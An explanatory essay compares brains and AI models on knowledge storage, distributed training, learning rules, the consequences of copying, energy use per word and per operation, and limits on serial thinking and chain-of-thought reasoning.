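A 16-bit weight stores much less than 16 bits of knowledge. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could do well only by memorising them. They then measured how many fewer bits it took to describe the strings with the model than without it. The models stored about 3.5 bits per weight at 16-bit precision, and doubling the precision to 32 bits raised this only to 3.8. The figure depends on the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight in a similar experiment with random labels.

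Updates to a model's weights are more redundant than the weights themselves, as engineers discovered when they tried to train one model in several distant places. Ordinary training averages the changes after every step, which requires very fast connections between chips. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) had eight groups of chips train their own copies for 500 steps before averaging the total changes, so the groups communicated 500 times less. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Discarding half the values in each update raised DiLoCo's perplexity only to 15.08. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), a replication, reached 13.73, against 13.68 for ordinary training.

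These were small models, of around 150 million weights, but later versions work on larger ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, matches ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights. In a test with 5 billion weights, it needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Its copies don't wait for one another, so their weights differ slightly most of the time. Copies can therefore share updates while they differ slightly, as long as they start from the same weights and are synchronised often enough. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduces a method called SparseLoCo, which leaves out 97–99% of each update and still ends with a lower error than DiLoCo.

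Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a model of 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time, then sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 weights. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, for a total of 896 bits per block, or about 0.22 bits per weight. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size trained in a data centre. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, a common-sense test, scoring 80.6% against 84.3%. The models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression, but the compression clearly didn't ruin the model.

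The table applies these figures to a model with a trillion weights.

| What is counted | Bits | Equivalent in 100-bit sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 bits of every weight | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 160 billion |
| Measured storage, 3.5 bits per weight | 3.5 × 10¹² | 35 billion |
| Compressed update, 0.22 bits per weight | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 billion |

Compression reduces Hinton's ratio by a factor of about 70. Some of what SparseLoCo leaves out is delayed rather than redundant, because each participant saves the unsent changes and adds most of their value to the next round. The gap is still enormous, so Hinton's point that copies can share far more than people holds. The exact ratio isn't very informative, since a compressed update may also contain far less knowledge than its size suggests.

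### How many copies can usefully learn at once

More bandwidth helps only if the copies have new information to share. The examples that contribute to one update form a batch, and adding copies makes the batch larger. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how the weights should change, just as a larger opinion poll gives a better estimate of what voters think. Past a certain size, the estimate is good enough that more examples hardly improve it.

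Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured where this happens. With small batches, doubling the batch halves the number of steps that training takes. They define the critical batch size as the point where training takes 20% more steps than this rule predicts. In models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights, it grew with the amount of training data but hardly at all with the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the relationship as

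B* = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the total number of training tokens and B* is the critical batch size in tokens. For a trillion tokens, B* is about 10 million. If each copy reads 10,000 tokens per step, 1,000 copies fill the batch, and adding thousands more would speed up training by less and less. Ten times as much data raises the limit only about threefold. The experiments behind the formula used far less than a trillion tokens, so these numbers are rough.

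Douillard and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the number of copies. Every copy trained for the same number of steps, so 64 copies processed far more text in total than four did.

| Copies | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.23 |
| 4 | 15.18 |
| 8 | 15.02 |
| 16 | 14.91 |
| 64 | 14.96 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first eight copies. Douillard and colleagues also trained a single model for eight times as many steps, which used as much data and computation as eight copies in parallel. It reached 14.72, better than the eight copies' 15.02, but took eight times as long. Training copies in parallel therefore saves time, though they learn somewhat less from the same data and computation. One copy could in principle train on all the data a thousand copies use, and would probably learn at least as much, but three months of training would take 250 years. A person can't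 read for 250 years, so the saving in time is a large part of why AI models have learned so much more than people.

Diminishing returns are less of a problem when each copy has different things to learn. In the main DiLoCo experiments, each copy was trained on a different kind of text, and the combined model ended up about as good as when the text was randomly mixed. But if only one copy in a thousand is trained on a fact, averaging shrinks the resulting change to a thousandth of its size, so the shared model may need many repetitions to learn that fact.

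Hinton's picture of thousands of agents pooling their experience also describes training better than everyday use, because conversations with users don't ordinarily change the model's weights. The copies can share what they learn from those conversations only after the company collects and trains on them.

### Backpropagation on unreliable hardware

Hinton's other main argument for digital machines is that they can use backpropagation, which finds each weight's effect on the error by working backwards from the output. Take a network with one neuron in each of two layers and no nonlinear function. The input is x = 1 and the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, so the first neuron outputs h = 0.5 and the second outputs y = 1. If the right answer is 0.6, the output is 0.4 too high. For an error measure of half the squared difference, the slopes are

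- for w₂: 0.4 × h = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- for w₁: 0.4 × w₂ × x = 0.4 × 2 × 1 = 0.8

The program moves each weight against its slope. With a step of 0.1 times the slope, w₂ becomes 1.98 and w₁ becomes 0.42, and the output falls from 1 to about 0.83, closer to 0.6.

The slope for w₁ depends on w₂, because w₁ affects the output only through the second neuron. A digital computer stores w₂ exactly. On an analogue chip, a component set to 2 might actually multiply by 1.7, and its response might be nonlinear in ways no one has measured. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) lists the need for perfect knowledge of the forward computation as a major drawback of backpropagation. The errors also multiply from layer to layer. If a program overestimates the effect of every layer by 5%, it overestimates the slope by a factor of about 11 after 50 layers. Errors that differ between components are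 worse, since they can push some weights in the wrong direction.

A simple alternative to backpropagation needs no model of the hardware. The machine changes one weight slightly, runs the network again and keeps the change if the error falls. This works on any device, but testing every weight of a trillion-weight model separately would take a trillion runs for one round of corrections. Backpropagation calculates how the error changes with every weight in one forward and one backward pass. Changing many weights at once takes fewer runs but makes it hard to tell which change helped.

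Researchers have therefore looked for local learning rules, in which each part of a network learns from signals available nearby. Hinton proposed one, the forward-forward algorithm, in 2022. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), a study of how such networks behave during training, explains that the algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. Each layer has a score called goodness, the sum of the squares of its neurons' outputs. Each layer changes its weights to raise its goodness when the network receives a true example, such as a picture of a 7 with the label "7", and to lower it when the network receives a false one, such as the same picture with the label "3". A layer can make these changes without information from the layers above it.

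The algorithm was also a response to the lack of evidence that brains use backpropagation. Backpropagation requires storing activity for a backward pass, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a paper that classifies learning algorithms by their biological basis, reports that there is no convincing evidence that the cortex does this.

Learning locally limits how well a network's layers can work together. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) points out that forward-forward in effect trains a series of shallow networks, one after another, instead of one deep network. Early layers can't adjust to later ones, and that coordination is much of what makes deep networks useful. The published results are correspondingly modest. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* reproduces Hinton's results on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten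 digits, and applies the method to sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Both tasks are tiny compared with training a large language model, and Hinton writes that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware.

Brains learn very well on unreliable hardware, so they must use some effective learning rule for it, even though researchers haven't found a good one. That rule could be better than backpropagation in some respects. If researchers discovered it, digital computers could probably run it too, perhaps inefficiently, and could still copy the result. Analogue chips can also avoid needing such a rule by running weights that a digital computer has trained. Of Hinton's two advantages, exact copying therefore looks more likely to last than backpropagation, because a better learning rule wouldn't remove it.

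### One model in many places

Because a model can be copied exactly, a company has to train a skill only once. If a training run costs a billion dollars and the model gives 100 billion answers, training adds one cent to the cost of each. A hospital that needs another surgeon has to find someone who has trained for years, but a company can run another copy of a model just by adding chips. An improvement to one copy can also reach every other copy within hours. One set of weights can even serve many specialised versions if the adjustments are very small, like the 13 numbers that improved a model's maths, since each version then needs only a few extra bytes.

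Because AI models can be copied exactly, thousands of agents can work at the same time, all as capable as the best available model. This helps most with work that divides into independent pieces, such as checking a thousand files for errors. It helps much less when each step depends on the one before, because agents have to wait for earlier steps to finish.

Copying also makes a model easier to study and to steal. Developers can return to a saved version, or test the same model under a thousand different conditions, which no psychologist can do with a person. But anyone who obtains a copy of the weights gets all of the model's abilities. The 2.4 trillion weights of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max would take up 1.2 terabytes at 4 bits each, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

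Copies also have the same faults. Suppose three people check a document, and each has an independent 10% chance of missing a particular mistake. The chance that at least two miss it is 2.8%, so a majority vote is much more reliable than one person. If three copies of a model each miss 10% of mistakes, and always the same ones, a majority vote still misses 10%. Real copies fall between these two cases, because they usually pick their words partly at random and may have different instructions, but a gap in what the model knows affects them all. Distillation can pass such faults on to other models, since the student model learns to imitate its teacher's mistakes too.

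Exact copies share the same security flaws. A person who finds wording that tricks one copy into ignoring its rules can probably use it on every other copy, whereas a con artist has to persuade each victim separately. Developers can also repair all the copies at once, but only after someone has noticed the fault, and by then it may have affected millions of conversations.

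## How much energy and memory do brains and AI models use?

A large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, compared with a brain's 20 watts, but it serves many people at once. A data centre that drew 100 megawatts while serving ten million people would use 10 watts per person, half as much as a brain. Which is more efficient depends heavily on the unit of work used to compare them.

### Energy per word

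Olin-Ammentorp calculates the brain's energy use per spoken word. People converse at a median rate of about 200 words a minute, and a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, or 6 joules a word. The figure is 12 joules a word for slow speakers, at 100 words a minute, and 4 for fast speakers, at 300.

Many language models use less energy per word than the brain. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on a single NVIDIA B200 AI chip. In ordinary conversation, the model used 0.151 joules per token when the chip handled 512 requests at once. Olin-Ammentorp allows two tokens per word, which gives about 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the brain's figure. English words average fewer than two tokens, so the model probably uses even less.

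However, this counts only the chip's energy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) cites Google figures that put the total energy of serving a model at about 1.7 times that of the active chips, once host computers, idle machines and building overheads are included. That raises the model's energy use to about 0.5 joules a word, still a twelfth of the brain's.

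The comparison covers fluent text of any quality. Many models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the user may never read most of them. With reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 32B averaged 7,035 tokens and 2,192 joules per answer on a set of problems, which is as much energy as a brain uses in almost two minutes. In conversation, it averaged 627 tokens and 95 joules per answer.

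### Energy per synaptic operation

Olin-Ammentorp also estimates the brain's efficiency from its parts, by treating each spike that reaches a synapse as one operation. Neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average, so with 10¹⁴ synapses the estimate is

(0.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) / 20 watts = 3.5 × 10¹² operations per joule

With 10¹⁵ synapses, the upper estimate, it is 35 trillion. One operation therefore takes between 29 and 290 femtojoules.

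The upper estimate looks too favourable to the brain. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) puts the energy of a synaptic event at 26 femtojoules, most of it for moving ions across cell membranes. If every spike caused such an event at each of 10¹⁵ synapses, synapses would use about 18 of the brain's 20 watts. But Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, cites a breakdown in which resting voltages take 38% of the brain's energy and spikes another 13%, which leaves less than half for synapses and everything else. So either there are fewer than 10¹⁵ synapses or many spikes have no effect at synapses. If 90% of spikes fail this way, as The Transmitter's column suggested may happen at some synapses, and only the successful ones count as operations, the estimate falls to between 0.35 and 3.5 trillion operations per joule.

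Most of the 170 AI chips in Olin-Ammentorp's survey perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approach or exceed that figure. The experimental chips that Narayanan and colleagues compared range from 4.2 trillion to almost 63 trillion operations per joule. Chip makers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so a fair comparison might halve these figures. Even then, a chip can match the brain's estimated efficiency per operation. Brains and AI systems differ more in where they store what they have learned.

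### Storing weights and fetching them

The brain has a capacity of between 59 and 590 terabytes if each synapse stores 4.7 bits, the estimated precision of its size. The largest memory among the 170 chips is 288 gigabytes, which is 200 to 2,000 times smaller. The weights of Qwen4-Max take up 1.2 terabytes in 4-bit form, about a fiftieth of the lower estimate for the brain.

This is an estimate of capacity, and people may use very little of it for facts they can recall. Sandberg mentions a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that a person learns perhaps a gigabit (125 megabytes) in a lifetime. The rest of the capacity may hold skills and the wiring for perception, or much of it may be redundant, so the brain's larger capacity doesn't mean that a person knows more than an AI model.

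A few hard drives could hold 59 terabytes, but a computer, unlike a brain, would have to move all that data to a processor to use it. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), a 16-bit calculation takes about 150 femtojoules, while fetching one bit from DRAM, the main memory of most AI chips, takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as doing one calculation with it. At that rate, reading 59 terabytes from DRAM once would take about 2,400 joules, roughly what the brain uses in two minutes.

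### Sharing the energy of loading

A language model has to load its active weights for every forward pass. Data centres keep the energy per token low by batching, or sharing each load among many users' requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula,

E(b) = (mb + k)/b = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch. The energy of loading the weights is k, which all the requests share, and m is the energy of the extra work that each request adds.

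Two measurements are enough to find k and m. In conversation, Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token with a batch of 128 and 0.151 with a batch of 512. The difference, 0.058 joules, equals k/128 − k/512, so k is about 9.9 joules. Subtracting k/512 from 0.151 gives about 0.13 joules for m. The table uses these values and two tokens per word.

| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word |
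|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 128 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 512 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

On these figures, the model uses over three times as much energy per word as a brain when it serves one person, and slightly less than a brain when it serves four. Only the last two rows rest on measurements, and a formula with two unknowns can fit any two measurements, so the first row needs a separate check. Yang and Armour provide one for other models. They ran seven model configurations on a server with eight H100 chips, an older NVIDIA design, and sent one request at a time. The models used between 9.8 and 33 joules per token, or about 20 to 66 joules per word. On average this was 6.6 times as much as with full batches, because the server produced tokens 11 times more slowly but drew only a third less power.

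Batching can't share everything. When a model writes the next token, it also consults stored data about the conversation so far, and each user's conversation is different. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, separate the two kinds of memory traffic. In simplified form, the data read per token is

W/b + cL

where W is the size of the weights, c is the data stored for each token of context, and L is the length of the context. A larger batch shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Niu and colleagues combined these two quantities with the time taken per token and predicted the average energy use of three models to within 3.73%, after calibrating the formula for each model and chip.

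Suppose a model's weights take up 64 gigabytes, each token of context takes up a quarter of a megabyte, and 128 users each have a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Each new token then requires 2.5 gigabytes of that user's own context and 0.5 gigabytes of weights, which is the 64 gigabytes divided among 128 users. Doubling the batch would save only 0.25 of these 3 gigabytes. It might also be impossible, because the context for 128 users already takes up 320 gigabytes, more than any chip in Olin-Ammentorp's survey can hold.

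This is why long chains of reasoning use so much energy. Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 conversations at a time but only 128 reasoning problems, which took twice as much energy per token. The reasoning answers also had 11 times as many tokens, so each took 23 times as much energy as a conversational answer. Yang and Armour found that tokens near the end of very long outputs took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the beginning.

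### The energy of learning

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the energy of human learning from the whole body's 100 watts, because people use their bodies to gather experience. Over 25 years this comes to

100 watts × 25 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 22 megawatt-hours

The brain alone would use 4.4 megawatt-hours. Olin-Ammentorp treats the figure for the whole body as equivalent to the energy used to train a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026. Training energy also depends on how much text the model is trained on, since twice as many tokens take about twice as much computation.

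Olin-Ammentorp says only that large training runs can take "billions of watt-hours". One billion watt-hours would sustain about 45 people for their first 25 years. Developers rarely publish the energy use of their most capable models, so any figure for a frontier model rests on assumptions. If training draws 100 megawatts for 90 days, it uses 216,000 megawatt-hours, enough to sustain about 10,000 people for their first 25 years. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, and including failed runs and earlier experiments would raise it.

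As with the financial cost of training, a company can spread this energy over all the work the model's copies do. Niu and colleagues cite Google's report that it processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens across all its products in May 2026. Spread over that month's tokens, the imagined training run would add 0.24 joules per token. Spread over a year at the same rate, it would add 0.02 joules. The energy added per token would be higher for a single model, because Google's total covers many models, but training can still become a minor part of the energy behind each answer. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) says that inference accounts for up to 90% of the energy a model uses over its lifetime. A person who learns for 25 years and then works for 40 has used 38% of the energy for those 65 years before starting work.

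The brain has a clearer advantage when it learns something new after its first 25 years. It learns while doing other things, with hardly any change in its energy use. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* reports that even intense concentration raises energy use in the active parts of the brain by less than 10%. Changing a model's weights usually takes a separate round of training, although a very small adjustment, such as the 13 numbers in the maths experiment by Morris and colleagues, leaves most of the weights unchanged.

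### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit has to release heat. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The loss of disorder in the bit has to be made up by more disorder in its surroundings, in the form of heat. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

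where k is now Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Brains and chips both use far more energy than the physical minimum for erasing one bit. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that a spike takes 23 picojoules, about 7.8 billion times that minimum. A synaptic event takes 26 femtojoules, about 9 million times the minimum, and a 16-bit calculation on a chip takes 150 femtojoules, about 50 million times the minimum. But a 16-bit calculation may erase many bits, which would raise its minimum. If it erases 1,000, the chip uses about 50,000 times the minimum for that calculation.

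The same uncertainty affects the brain, and Sandberg shows how much it matters with two ways of counting. In a simple model of a neural network, each spike destroys about one bit of information. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, the minimum power is 0.3 billionths of a watt, and the brain uses about 70 billion times that. The other count starts from a detailed simulation of ion channels, which takes about 1.2 million calculations a second for each synapse. If every one of those calculations erased a bit, the minimum for 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses would be nearly 3 watts, only a seventh of what the brain uses. (Sandberg's own ratios differ a little, because he used a value for the limit that is less than half the correct one.)

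The first count probably misses a lot of what happens between spikes. The second assumes that a synapse does everything a program has to do to imitate it. This is doubtful, because a physical process need not carry out the calculations used to simulate it. A falling stone, for example, doesn't solve equations. We therefore can't use Landauer's limit to judge which of the two systems is closer to perfect efficiency. The limit is also not a realistic target for fast machines. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a forum post, summarises Jacob Cannell's argument that reliable computation at speed needs a substantial multiple of the minimum energy, because heat disturbs weaker signals.

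### What a fair unit of work would be

Several papers from 2026 still present the brain as far more efficient than AI. Chiel and colleagues call brains "by far the most energy efficient computing devices that we know" and point out that a human brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the enormous energy that AI often needs. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) says that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI.

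The comparison with a supercomputer is again based only on power. A million brains use 20 megawatts. At 0.3 joules a word, B200 chips using the same power could produce as many words as 20 million people talking. Toyoizumi and colleagues are right about a single learner, but their point is weaker when thousands of copies share what was learned in one training run.

Chiel and colleagues have a better argument about what brains do. Their example is driving to work, which people find easy but whose difficulty engineers greatly underestimated. A machine that can't do a task has no efficiency at that task, however little energy it uses to produce words.

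Chiel and colleagues think a fair comparison may need a "BioFlop", a biological equivalent of a single calculation on a chip. A precise definition would not be enough, because brains and computers may need very different numbers of operations for the same task. In Sandberg's example, a person might take an hour to add up a thousand numbers, and their brain would use 72,000 joules in that time. A computer using Sandberg's average of 25 billionths of a joule per operation could do the thousand additions with 25 millionths of a joule, almost 3 billion times less.

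Sandberg was responding to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who claimed in 2015 that a computer with the brain's storage and processing power would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg objected that this implied a higher processing speed for the brain than most estimates do, and that calculations of this kind "will give you any answer you want". Machines can now hold fluent conversations on a few kilowatts, so at least some human abilities need far less power than Krauss's figure.

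According to *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), energy per token ignores how wordy a model is. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) shows that a longer answer can lower the energy per token while raising the total energy used. A model that pads its answers could therefore look more efficient than it is.

A fairer unit is a task completed to a given standard, with the energy of failed attempts included. Yang and Armour measured this for the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Models that solved at least 80% of the problems used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. Students get three hours for 15 problems. The brain of a student who solves 12 uses 60 watt-hours in that time, or 5 per correct answer, which is well within the models' range. Counting the whole body raises this to 25 watt-hours per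 correct answer, and counting the rest of the data centre would raise the models' figures too. Most people would solve few of these problems in any amount of time, so their energy per correct answer would be much higher.

### Where energy limits AI

Energy limits AI most in devices that carry their own power and serve one user. A battery that holds one kilowatt-hour could power a 20-watt brain for 50 hours. The same battery could run Yang and Armour's eight-chip server for about 35 minutes, because the server drew at least 1.7 kilowatts while handling a single request. A robot would also need energy to move.

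Smaller models are much easier to run on a phone or robot. A model with 4 billion weights of 4 bits each takes up 2 gigabytes, and fetching all of it from DRAM for each token takes about 0.08 joules. If memory traffic used all the energy, a 15 watt-hour phone battery could power the generation of more than 600,000 tokens. But a model with anything like the knowledge of the largest ones is hard to fit on such a device. When Yang and Armour ran two models that were too big for a chip's fast memory, and kept the remaining weights in slower memory, energy per token was 1.8 to 7.2 times what they would expect for models that fit. A phone or robot can instead send its requests to a data centre and benefit from batching, as long as it has a connection and can wait for the reply.

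In a data centre, the energy needed to produce a single answer is rarely an obstacle. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys enough electricity for a B200 to produce about 60 million words. Yang and Armour compared several chips that could deliver the same throughput and found that the hardware would cost $24,000 to $34,000 and its electricity $500 to $1,700 a year. Total power can still limit how many copies of a model a site can run, and national grids may limit the number of such sites.

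AI systems can also use extra energy to improve an answer. *Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence* notes that companies can add servers, while the brain has to fit inside a skull. A person with a hard problem can take longer or ask for help, but can't run their brain at 200 watts. When Yang and Armour let four models write more than 32,000 tokens per answer, the models' scores on the 2026 AIME rose by 7 to 25 percentage points, and they used up to 6.1 times as much energy. In the last doubling of the token limit, one model used 1 watt-hour for each extra point, and another used 239.

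## What limits how fast and how long each can think?

Brains and language models both think in steps. How fast they think depends on how long each step takes, and how far they can get depends on how much carries over from one step to the next.

### The hundred-step argument

A neuron usually takes several milliseconds to gather its inputs and fire, while a transistor switches in far less than a billionth of a second. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued from this slowness that the brain must do a huge number of things at once at every step. A person can recognise a familiar face in about half a second. If each neuron takes 5 milliseconds, there is time for only 100 to fire one after another, whereas a conventional program might execute millions of instructions in sequence to do the same job.

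The number of steps could be even lower. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on what it would take to make machines our equals, says the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, which leaves time for 20 steps.

Neurons are slow, but their timing can be precise. A single optic nerve fibre can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within 1 millisecond (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). One neural step may also do more computation than one step of a simple program. If an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match a single neuron, a chain of 100 neurons is comparable to 500 to 800 layers.

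The hundred-step argument applies only to quick reactions. The brain is full of loops, so the same neurons can work on a problem repeatedly, and a person who thinks for an hour has time for about 720,000 steps. The main limit on longer thought is how little a person can keep in mind at once.

### Seven items and ten bits a second

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that its capacity is seven items, give or take two. A familiar group of things can count as one item. The digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 2, 0, 0 and 1 are eight items, but a person who sees them as the years 1945 and 2001 has only two to remember. Unfamiliar material is harder to group. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the school method requires multiplying 16 pairs of digits, so most people need paper to keep track of the results.

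Zheng and Meister estimated how much information passes through a person who is doing something, from perception to action. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and Meister describes the measure to The Transmitter as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. At the one bit per letter of English text used earlier, the typist's rate is

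2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits each key, which doesn't affect the text. It also treats predictable letters as easy, which fits the fact that typists slow down sharply when typing random characters. Most people type more slowly than this typist. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits a second by the same method.

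Slow fingers don't seem to explain the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder identified the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, with very little movement, which is 11.8 bits a second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other activities.

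| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing between signals in a laboratory | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The laboratory figure comes from a line of research that began in 1952. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice task and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of that number. At 5 bits a second, doubling the options adds one bit, which takes another fifth of a second to process.

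Ten bits a second is a round number for results that differ by a factor of ten, and some of that spread comes from differences in method. Listening to English is rated at 13 bits a second, based on 160 words a minute. At the same number of bits per word, a speaker would have to talk at 480 words a minute to reach 39 bits a second. People don't normally talk that fast, so the information in the two rows must have been counted differently.

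Even 50 bits a second is tiny next to what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one eye's 6 million cone cells at 1.6 billion bits a second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second. They attribute much of the gap to the senses working in parallel while deliberate thought does one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, though considering them all at once would be a great advantage. One possible reason is that nervous systems first evolved to steer an animal that could only be in one place at a time. Zheng and Meister add that this doesn't explain how the brain's circuits produce the restriction, which Meister calls "a deep mystery" in Scientific American.

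Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects in The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and catch themselves when they trip. Including them would give a much higher rate, though he finds the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The estimate also measures the outcome of thinking rather than the processing that leads to it. A grandmaster who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 moves may think hard the whole time but produces only 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second.

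It is also unclear whether thoughts form faster than people can express them. Zheng and Meister predict that a brain implant such as Neuralink would let its user communicate at only about 10 bits a second, no better than a telephone would. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, agrees that extra electrodes will probably bring diminishing returns, because a person still has to form and confirm each intention. But all existing measurements come from people acting through an ordinary body, and Jiang leaves open how fast any hidden stream of thought might run.

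### Why some problems need more than one pass

A forward pass is a little like the first half-second of recognising a face. Each layer processes every part of the input at once, but the layers run one after another, and engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network. A longer input increases the computation in each layer but doesn't add layers, which is a problem for tasks where each step depends on the one before.

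Suppose three cards lie in the order A, B, C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, but doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to find the final order, although counting steps is enough to locate someone who moves forwards and backwards along a line. Following the cards through one swap at a time takes 128 steps for 128 swaps. A quicker method is to work out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring swaps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. This takes only 7 rounds for 128 swaps, but every doubling of the list adds another round, so a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few layers for a long enough list.

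*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what this means for transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a reasonable number of parts, including gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. Tracking swaps among five or more cards almost certainly lies outside this class. Merrill and Sabharwal asked what changes if the model can write intermediate tokens, usually called a chain of thought, and read them back before it answers. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens, with rough step counts for n = 1,000.

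| Steps written | For n = 1,000 | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | Little more, if anything |
| About n | 1,000 | Tracking anything that has a fixed number of states, such as the order of five cards |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Finding out whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

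Polynomial time means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Attention then looks up whatever the earlier tokens recorded. In symbols,

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

so any problem that a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps is one that some transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens.

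The limits depend on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. The positive results assume slightly idealised transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist but don't show that training will find them. The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they don't predict the length at which a particular model will fail.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured that length in small transformers. Each network read a random series of reorderings of five objects and had to name the final arrangement. The reorderings were chosen so that only 60 arrangements were possible, so guessing would be right 1.7% of the time. Without written steps, a network with 2 layers could follow about 8 reorderings, one with 4 layers about 30, and one with 8 layers about 110. The team gave these networks the right answer at every position during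 training, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain these limits.

Networks that wrote down the arrangement after every reordering were always right on series of up to 128 reorderings, the longest tested. When meaningless filler replaced these written steps, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%. Filler gives the network more tokens to process, but none of them contains the result of an earlier step.

Some of the failures were due to training, not to having too few layers. Networks that wrote down only every second arrangement, or fewer, did no better than guessing. Yet a four-layer network could follow 30 reorderings in one pass, so it should have been able to combine two. For another set of reorderings, a one-pass solution provably exists, but training didn't find it.

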